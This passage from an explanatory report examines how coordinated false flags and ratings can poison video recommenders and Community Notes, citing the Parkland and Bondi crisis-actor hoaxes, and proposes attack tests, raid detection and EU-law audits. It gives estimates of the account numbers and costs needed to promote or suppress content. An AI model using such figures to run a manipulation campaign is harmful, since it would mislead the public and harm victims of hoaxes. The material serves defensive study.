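| 0.24 (the lower half) | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the threshold) | 31.6% |

They estimate the cost at $30.50 for one note, nearly all of it for ten phone plans. These results cover only the equation and assume that no honest users respond once the note appears. X's full system also looks for accounts that rate together, rechecks scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

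The study also found that the equation itself can sometimes raise a note's score when someone rates it "not helpful". If everyone at viewpoint −0.5 rates a note 1 and someone at −1 rates it 0, the best-fit line becomes steeper, and its height at viewpoint 0, which is the note's score, goes up. An engineer who borrows the equation for flags should test for this, since a sincere flag could promote a hoax.

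Suppression seems to need more accounts, at least when the aim is to hide a whole class of notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings. When about 20 per cent of raters marked down helpful notes from one side, the algorithm hid all of that side's helpful notes and treated the other side's as before. With polarised raters who mostly rated their own side's notes, or mostly the other side's, as few as 5 per cent could be enough. A filter is meant to remove raters who disagree with the final verdicts more than a third of the time. It stopped working when about 12 per cent of raters marked down every helpful note, because they were changing the verdicts it judged them against.

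The study's data included about 1.15 million raters on X, so 5 per cent would be about 58,000 accounts. But as with videos, a group's share of the people who rate a given note matters more than its share of all raters.

X's new defence counters that local majority by asking a random sample of contributors to rate a note, then recalculating its score from those ratings alone. If the new score differs too much from the original, X holds the note back. If X samples 1 per cent of contributors, a group needs a hundred times as many accounts, which raises the estimated cost to about $3,000 per note.

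A video platform could borrow this idea without the rest of Community Notes. At the planning rate, 1,000 honest flags imply about a million viewers. The 2,000 coordinated accounts are two thirds of those who chose to react, but only 0.2 per cent of viewers. If the platform asked 1,000 randomly chosen viewers whether the video answered their search, about two of them would be coordinated accounts. Many of the rest might not know the answer, and some would ignore the question.

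Goyal and colleagues suggest also weighting each rater by how well their past ratings track the quality of notes after the effect of viewpoint is removed. This works like Facebook's score but needs no fact-checkers. On popular notes, it matched the standard algorithm's accuracy with 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings. When the researchers replaced some users' ratings with partisan, random or always-favourable ones, those users' average weight fell to about half that of honest users. At half weight, 2,000 accounts would count as much as 1,000 honest ones, which would leave p near 0.5. New raters start with a normal weight, so new accounts would avoid even that reduction until they had a rating history.

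#### Agreement is slow and can fall apart

Only 8.3 per cent of notes written up to January 2025 reached the public, after an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite. YouTube removed the Hogg clip at about noon on the day after its upload, so a note with the average delay would have appeared at roughly the same time, after most of the 200,000 views.

Some notes also disappear after being displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that once a note appears, raters who usually agree with its writer become more favourable to it, and those who usually disagree become less so. This split was much wider for notes that later disappeared. Which notes are displayed also depends on a small number of very active raters. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reran X's system without its 10 to 10,000 most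 active raters and found that the set of displayed notes was unstable across that whole range.

### Deference to recognised sources

All of these methods struggle when most of the people who react are sincerely wrong. For topics like vaccines, El Mhamdi suggested in the Future of Life Institute interview that a platform could identify the official accounts of institutions such as Harvard Medical School, use software to work out what they say on the topic, and give those accounts more power over that topic. He called this "epistocracy", rule by the knowledgeable, and compared it to the US drug regulator relying on experts rather than a public vote to approve a medicine. He described it as an open line of research and had no results to report.

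Experts would need far more weight than ordinary users to change the outcome. Suppose ten institutions reject a video that 2,000 accounts approve and 1,000 people flag. To bring p down to 0.1, each institution has to count as much as 1,700 ordinary users. This would deliberately create what El Mhamdi warned about, a handful of accounts with enormous amplitude. Anyone who hijacked one of them would have nearly as much influence as all 2,000 approving accounts combined.

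Someone also has to choose the institutions. For vaccines the choice is fairly easy, because medical bodies publish their evidence and mostly agree. It is much harder for a disputed election or a war, where a government might put its own agencies on the list. The morning after a shooting, medical bodies also wouldn't know whether a teenager on television is an actor. Hogg's classmates and the local station that had interviewed him knew he wasn't, but a list of national experts would probably have left them out.

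The platform's trust in an institution also shouldn't extend to other people who re-upload its footage. With the Hogg clip, the television station had earned trust, but the person who re-uploaded its footage with a false description had not. A safer rule would trust only what the institution posts from its own account.

Even when a platform says it favours recognised sources, viewers may not see them. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used automated accounts with no viewing history to study YouTube's recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Television channels kept some advantage, but the recommendations marginalised the press and radio and gave far-left and far-right figures disproportionate visibility among political content.

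### Trusted flaggers and repeat offenders in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to prioritise notices from "trusted flaggers" acting within their field of expertise, and to decide on them without undue delay. A national regulator grants the status to organisations that show expertise in detecting illegal content, independence from platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective work. Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their notices at least once a year. If a platform tells the regulator that a trusted flagger has sent many imprecise or inaccurate notices, the regulator can investigate. It suspends the flagger's status during the investigation and can revoke it afterwards.

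Article 23 requires a platform to warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices and, if they continue, to stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. The platform must judge each case individually, considering the number of unfounded notices, their share of everything the person sent, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, the person's intent. The rule suits one account that sends 2,000 false notices much better than 2,000 accounts that send one each, because the platform can't treat any of those senders as frequent unless it can show that the same people control the accounts.

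Both articles govern notices about illegal content. A video can have a false label without breaking any law, and a dislike or a "not interested" click isn't a notice. Neither article covers how a platform weights feedback when it trains a recommender. A platform could stop processing someone's notices under Article 23 and keep training its search model on that person's dislikes, so an auditor should check whether a suspension also applies to the training data.

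## Test the system and prepare for breaking news

Engineers can test how well their weighting and aggregation rules work together by attacking a copy of their system. The test requires the training log, so only the platform can run it, but an auditor can ask for the results.

### Attack a copy of the system

1. Copy the training log up to a fixed date into an offline system that serves no users. Keep the account IDs.
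2. Choose one topic and a fixed list of queries about it, such as "Parkland shooting" and "David Hogg". Train the model on the unaltered log and save the top 20 results for each query.
3. Add simulated feedback to the log from a coordinated group that approves false videos on the topic.
4. Retrain every part that learns from the log, including any classifier, and recalculate any shared cut-off.
5. Save the top 20 results again. Trained raters then label each video in either list as accurate, false or unrelated, without knowing which list it came from.
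6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for suppression, with the group rejecting accurate videos instead.

The raters have to read each video's title and description as well as watch it, because the footage in the Hogg clip was genuine.

Two training runs on the same log can give slightly different results, so the engineers should repeat both versions several times. If the number of false videos for a query varies between one and three without an attack, a rise from two to three under attack could be due to chance.

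The engineers should also test several versions of the simulated group, such as 20 hyperactive accounts, hundreds of accounts that react once each, or accounts that react honestly except on the chosen topic. They should test new videos as well as established ones.

An offline replay leaves out the exposure loop, in which a high position brings a hoax more views. Engineers can approximate the loop by simulating viewers who mostly click the top results, adding those clicks to the log and retraining several times. Google's team also used simulated users to measure the effect of a dislike. But each added round makes the result depend more on how realistic the simulated viewers are.

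### Set a pass mark for each query

A platform might require that a simulated attack by 1 per cent of a topic's active accounts change false videos' share of any query's top 20 results by no more than five percentage points, or one video. If 40,000 accounts gave feedback on Parkland videos in the past month, the simulated group would have 400 accounts. If a query's top 20 contained two false videos before the attack, the system would pass with three afterwards and fail with four.

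This is a demanding test, because those 400 accounts far outnumber the ten or so honest rejections that a video with 10,000 viewers is likely to get. But a group of that size is realistic. De Toni and colleagues cite an estimate that hiring 100 real users to interact with a profile costs between $0.80 and $3, so 400 would cost no more than $12. They also describe a study of music recommendations in which fans who controlled as little as 0.01 per cent of the training data made an under-represented artist much more visible. The platform should therefore also test groups far smaller than 1 per cent.

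A test that only counts false videos will miss a hoax that climbs from 19th place to first, because the count stays the same. The platform can detect the climb by adding up the nDCG weights, described earlier, of all the false videos. First place has a weight of 1 and 19th place has a weight of 0.23, so the climb raises the total by 0.77. If the platform allows a rise of at most 0.3, the system fails the test. It would still pass if a single new false video entered at tenth place or lower.

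Suppression needs a separate measure, because the number of false videos in the top 20 stays the same if the group pushes out a survivor's video and an unrelated clip replaces it. The engineers should also count the accurate videos in the top 20. They should record the position of the video under attack too, since the count of accurate videos won't change if another accurate one takes its place.

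#### How an average hides a failure

In this invented test, the platform ran 1,000 queries and the group attacked two of them.

| Query | False videos in the top 20 before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parkland shooting" | 1 | 2 | Pass |
| "David Hogg" | 2 | 7 | Fail |
| Each of the other 998 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Pass |

The attack put six false videos among 20,000 results, which raised the average share of false videos by 0.03 percentage points. A dashboard that rounds to one decimal place would show no change, even though more than a third of the results for a teenager's name are false.

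An average weighted by views can hide even more. Digiday's *The Rundown* (2026) quotes YouTube's chief executive as saying that Shorts, the site's short videos, average 200 billion views a day. The Hogg clip had just over 200,000 views when YouTube removed it, or about one for every million that Shorts now gets in a day.

The platform should report its worst queries and list every one that failed. With 1,000 queries, a few may fail by chance, so the engineers should run the failed ones again before looking for a cause.

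### Warning signs on the live system

A sudden rise in rejections is the simplest sign of poisoning. If viewers independently rejected videos at the planning rate, a video with 10,000 viewers would receive 30 or more rejections about once in four million cases. But some videos deserve far more rejections than average, so an unusual count is a reason to check who sent the rejections and when.

Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2019), in *You Know What to Do*, studied "raids", in which people on another site organise to fill a video's comments with abuse. A typical raid starts with a link on 4chan's politics board, sometimes with the words "you know what to do". The earlier research that supplied their data found two useful signs of a raid. Hateful comments came faster when the timing of YouTube comments closely matched the timing of posts in the 4chan thread. The same YouTube accounts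 also tended to comment on several of the videos with this close match.

A platform could look for both patterns in flags. Neither proves that the flags are false, since people who share a link to a video that really is a hoax would also arrive together. A group that coordinates its flags may leave weaker traces than a raid does, because its members need only agree on a target and can flag it at different times.

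#### Predicting which videos raiders will target

Mariconti and colleagues then asked whether a platform could identify likely raid targets when they were uploaded. They began with 1,217 videos linked on the 4chan board in the summer of 2016. They classed 428 as raided because these videos received more than about nine hateful comments a day and the comments came within a day of the thread's activity. The other 789 had no hateful comments, and their comments were much less closely timed to the thread. For comparison, they added 14,444 popular YouTube videos with the same mix of categories.

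One classifier used each video's title, description, tags, category and length. A second used an automatic transcript of the speech, and a third used a computer-generated description of the thumbnail. The researchers combined the three scores. They trained the system on equal numbers of raided and other videos and tested it on 85 raided videos among 14,890 others.

The combined system reached an AUC of 0.94, which means it scores a random raided video higher than a random non-raided one 94 per cent of the time. The first classifier did just as well alone, and the combined system gave it more than 98 per cent of the weight.

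The figure is less impressive than it looks because the system could score well by recognising political topics. Raided videos tended to mention the police, guns and race, while the comparison videos were more often about music, films and love. When the system had to separate raided videos from other videos linked on 4chan, the AUC fell to 0.80.

Raids are also rare. The system caught about 75 of the 85 raided videos (88 per cent), but only about 3 per cent of its warnings were correct. It must have raised about 2,500 warnings, which fits the researchers' estimate that 16 per cent of videos would need action. Across YouTube, where raids are surely rarer than in the test set, an even smaller share of warnings would be correct.

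The study predicts which videos will attract hateful comments, but false flags may have different targets. To predict those targets, a platform would need to train a model on confirmed false-flag campaigns. It should also avoid lowering the rank of videos it predicts will be attacked, because that is what the attackers want. Mariconti and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of comments or telling the uploader that a raid may be coming. The equivalent for flags would be to review them before any model learns from them.

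### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can't copy the training log, but they can watch what the live system recommends to sock puppets, which are automated accounts or browsers that imitate viewers. Liu, Wu and Resnick used them to test YouTube's feedback buttons. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak published a much larger study, *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, at the ICWSM conference in 2026.

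The study had 18 conditions with 1,000 puppets in each. Before the test, every puppet watched about 100 videos for 30 seconds each. Depending on the condition, none, a quarter or half of these videos were harmful. Over the next 30 rounds, each puppet received recommendations and chose a video, usually one near the top. A classifier scored the recommendations for hate, sexual content and physical harm, based on their titles and descriptions. Some puppets saw YouTube's order unchanged. For others, the software moved likely harmful videos to the bottom or replaced them with harmless ones.

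With no intervention, 8.48 per cent of homepage recommendations were harmful in the final round, compared with 0.93 per cent of those beside a video. Some of the homepage videos counted as harmful may have been harmless, as the classifier was wrong about 6 per cent of the time on its test set. But if it often made that mistake, the 0.93 per cent figure would probably be higher too.

| Harmful videos in the puppet's training | Change in harmful share of the homepage, no intervention | Change when software moved harmful videos down |
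|---|---|---|
| None | +2.5 points | +0.8 points |
| A quarter | +0.6 points | −0.9 points |
| Half | −1.7 points | −3.1 points |

These changes are in YouTube's original recommendations, before the software rearranged them, so the puppets' choices did affect later recommendations. Replacing harmful videos worked less well than moving them down, perhaps because the random substitutes gave the recommender little information about the puppet's preferences.

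Puppets with no harmful history still received more harmful videos over time. This could be due to popular videos, an error in YouTube's model or false feedback from other people, but the experiment can't separate these causes. Li and colleagues used signed-out browsers that only watched videos, so the study doesn't measure the effects of flags, dislikes or search.

Outsiders could apply part of the offline test to search. After a shooting, they could enter the same queries from fresh browsers every hour, save the top 20 results and have trained raters label them. This would show how many false videos ranked highly and for how long, but not why, because outsiders can't see how many accounts flagged a video, what label the platform recorded or how much weight it gave each account.

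In *A Platform ‘Weaponized’*, Barrett and Hendrix (2022) urged YouTube to disclose the criteria its algorithms use and the weight given to each, and to provide researchers with random samples of videos. That would help, but studying feedback abuse would also require data on who clicked what, which raises privacy problems.

### The first hours after a shooting

The defences described so far are weakest during breaking news, when a new video has few honest reactions and accounts have no record on the topic. A platform can take four main measures in those first hours, and it should decide in advance who can start each one.

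#### Raise recognised news sources

YouTube has relied mainly on this approach since 2017. After the Las Vegas shooting that October, the fifth result for "Las Vegas shooting" was a video calling the attack a false flag, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Enacts Search Algorithm Changes After Las Vegas Conspiracy Videos Run Rampant* (2017). Two days after the attack, YouTube brought forward a planned search change favouring authoritative sources, according to the Benton Institute's *YouTube Tweaks Search Results as Las Vegas Conspiracy Theories Rise to Top*. By November, YouTube was also showing verified news sources under "Breaking News" on the homepage and "Top News" in search, a spokeswoman told Fortune (2017).

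The change seems to have had some effect. According to a news report saved by News Sniffer, the same Las Vegas search then returned far more reputable videos, mostly from mainstream news organisations. One conspiracy video stayed prominent for a while, and YouTube kept recommending false material beside other conspiracy videos. This was one reporter's informal comparison, made when newsrooms were publishing more coverage anyway. Four months later, hoaxes still ranked highly in searches for David Hogg.

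YouTube later added short text previews of news stories to search, with warnings that details could change, according to MediaWell. The previews help fill a gap in the first hours of breaking news because, as Search Engine Journal explains, news organisations can publish an article faster than a video. Barrett and Hendrix report that YouTube's 2019 changes to its recommendations led it to recommend fewer conspiracy videos, but that people could still find a troubling amount of extremist content by searching.

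Today the Top News shelf can appear in anyone's search results, and users can't dismiss it. The Breaking News shelf appears on the homepages of signed-in adults, who can dismiss it, according to YouTube. Signed-out puppets like those in the ICWSM study would never see that shelf. For major events, a search may also bring up a panel of links to news articles. YouTube chooses sources using machine-learning signals that outside human evaluators help train, and it relies on Google News to detect breaking news.

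These features can disadvantage witnesses and independent video makers. YouTube acknowledges that raw footage, commentary and satire may appear less often on the Breaking News shelf, which gives priority to reporting. The shelf might therefore leave out footage like the video Hogg filmed during the shooting. A source's past news coverage can count in its favour, and a witness usually has none. The article panel links only to websites with an eligible YouTube channel, so it can miss a small local newsroom. A platform can reduce these disadvantages by reserving the top few places for news organisations and ranking everything else as usual.

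#### Delay learning from new feedback

The platform can record feedback on the event without letting it change any shared score for, say, a day. A user's "Not interested" clicks can still filter that user's own recommendations.

In the earlier example of 15 honest flags against 20 approvals, p moves towards 0.571 if the platform averages over accounts and learns immediately. If the platform waits until a million people have watched the hoax and 1,000 have flagged it, p moves towards 0.020 instead.

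The delay protects the model, but in this example a million people still see the hoax. If news sources replace the hoax at the top of the page, fewer people see it, but honest flags also build up more slowly. The delay is therefore most useful for giving reviewers time to check the video. But the delay also holds back an accurate eyewitness video that honest viewers approve.

#### Send flagged videos to people

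Human review doesn't help if reviewers answer the wrong question. In December 2025, gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. They also wounded Arsen Ostrovsky, who learned just before surgery that AI-generated images were portraying him as a crisis actor, according to The Straits Times' *Bondi Beach attack survivor tells of ‘trauma’ of online AI images*.

Four men repeated the claim in a YouTube video, calling Ostrovsky's injury "very crisis actor-ish" and mentioning makeup. Ostrovsky complained, and people reported the video several times. Associated Press' *YouTube defends video that falsely claims Sydney massacre survivor is 'crisis actor'* (2026) reported that Google executive Rachel Lord told an Australian inquiry in July 2026 that the video met YouTube's standards and would stay online after a review at "quite senior levels". Lord explained that the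 rules focus on denying that an event or deaths happened, rather than on questioning whether one person was a victim, according to City Hub's *Royal Commission Examines YouTube Response To Bondi Attack Misinformation*.

YouTube's reviewers decided whether the video broke a rule, but a search model needs labels that show how well a video answers a query. If a platform turned "no violation" into the label "relevant", a rejected complaint would help promote the hoax. Reviewers should therefore also record whether the video makes a false claim about the event, so that the platform can rank it lower without removing it. Reports of the inquiry don't say where the video ranked or how YouTube used the flags in training.

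Li and colleagues cite Google figures showing that only about 37 per cent of the videos users flag are removed. The other 63 per cent presumably include videos like the one about Ostrovsky, so they can't all be false flags. They also cite a finding that more than 70 per cent of moderation decisions on YouTube and Pinterest come over 30 days after someone posts the content. This suggests that a platform needs a separate, faster queue for breaking news, although it doesn't measure how quickly moderators respond to a flag, because people may flag old videos.

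#### Roll the model back

If false feedback has already changed the model, engineers can restore a copy saved before the event. This removes the effects of the attack, but it also removes every honest correction made since the copy was saved, including those on other topics. The restored model has no useful data on the new videos, so it has to rank them by their titles and sources.

The engineers also have to remove the suspect feedback from the training log, or the model will learn from it again in the next run. If the group had been preparing its accounts for months, the group may already have influenced yesterday's copy. If only a shared cut-off has moved, the engineers can recalculate it without the suspect clicks, which takes much less work than retraining the recommender.

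### What EU law requires

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, public debate and public security. Each assessment must consider how the recommender and moderation systems affect these risks. It must also consider whether intentional manipulation of the service, including inauthentic use or automated exploitation, affects them.

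Real people who agree to file false flags from their own accounts are manipulating the service on purpose, even if they don't use bots. An assessment that covers only fake accounts would therefore leave out some of the manipulation Article 34 describes.

Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. The measures it lists include testing and adapting recommender systems. The article doesn't set a passing score or require the simulated attack described above, so a platform could comply in another way.

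Published totals of flags and removals can't show whether such measures work against feedback abuse. The 37 per cent removal figure doesn't separate honest mistakes from coordinated false flags, or measure how either affected rankings. Article 37 also requires an independent audit every year and gives the auditors access to relevant data, so they can ask for the results of each attack test for every query and a list of the models that learn from flags. Article 34 requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for each risk assessment for at least three years. If a platform used the tests in its assessment, the auditors should be able to compare this year's results with last year's.
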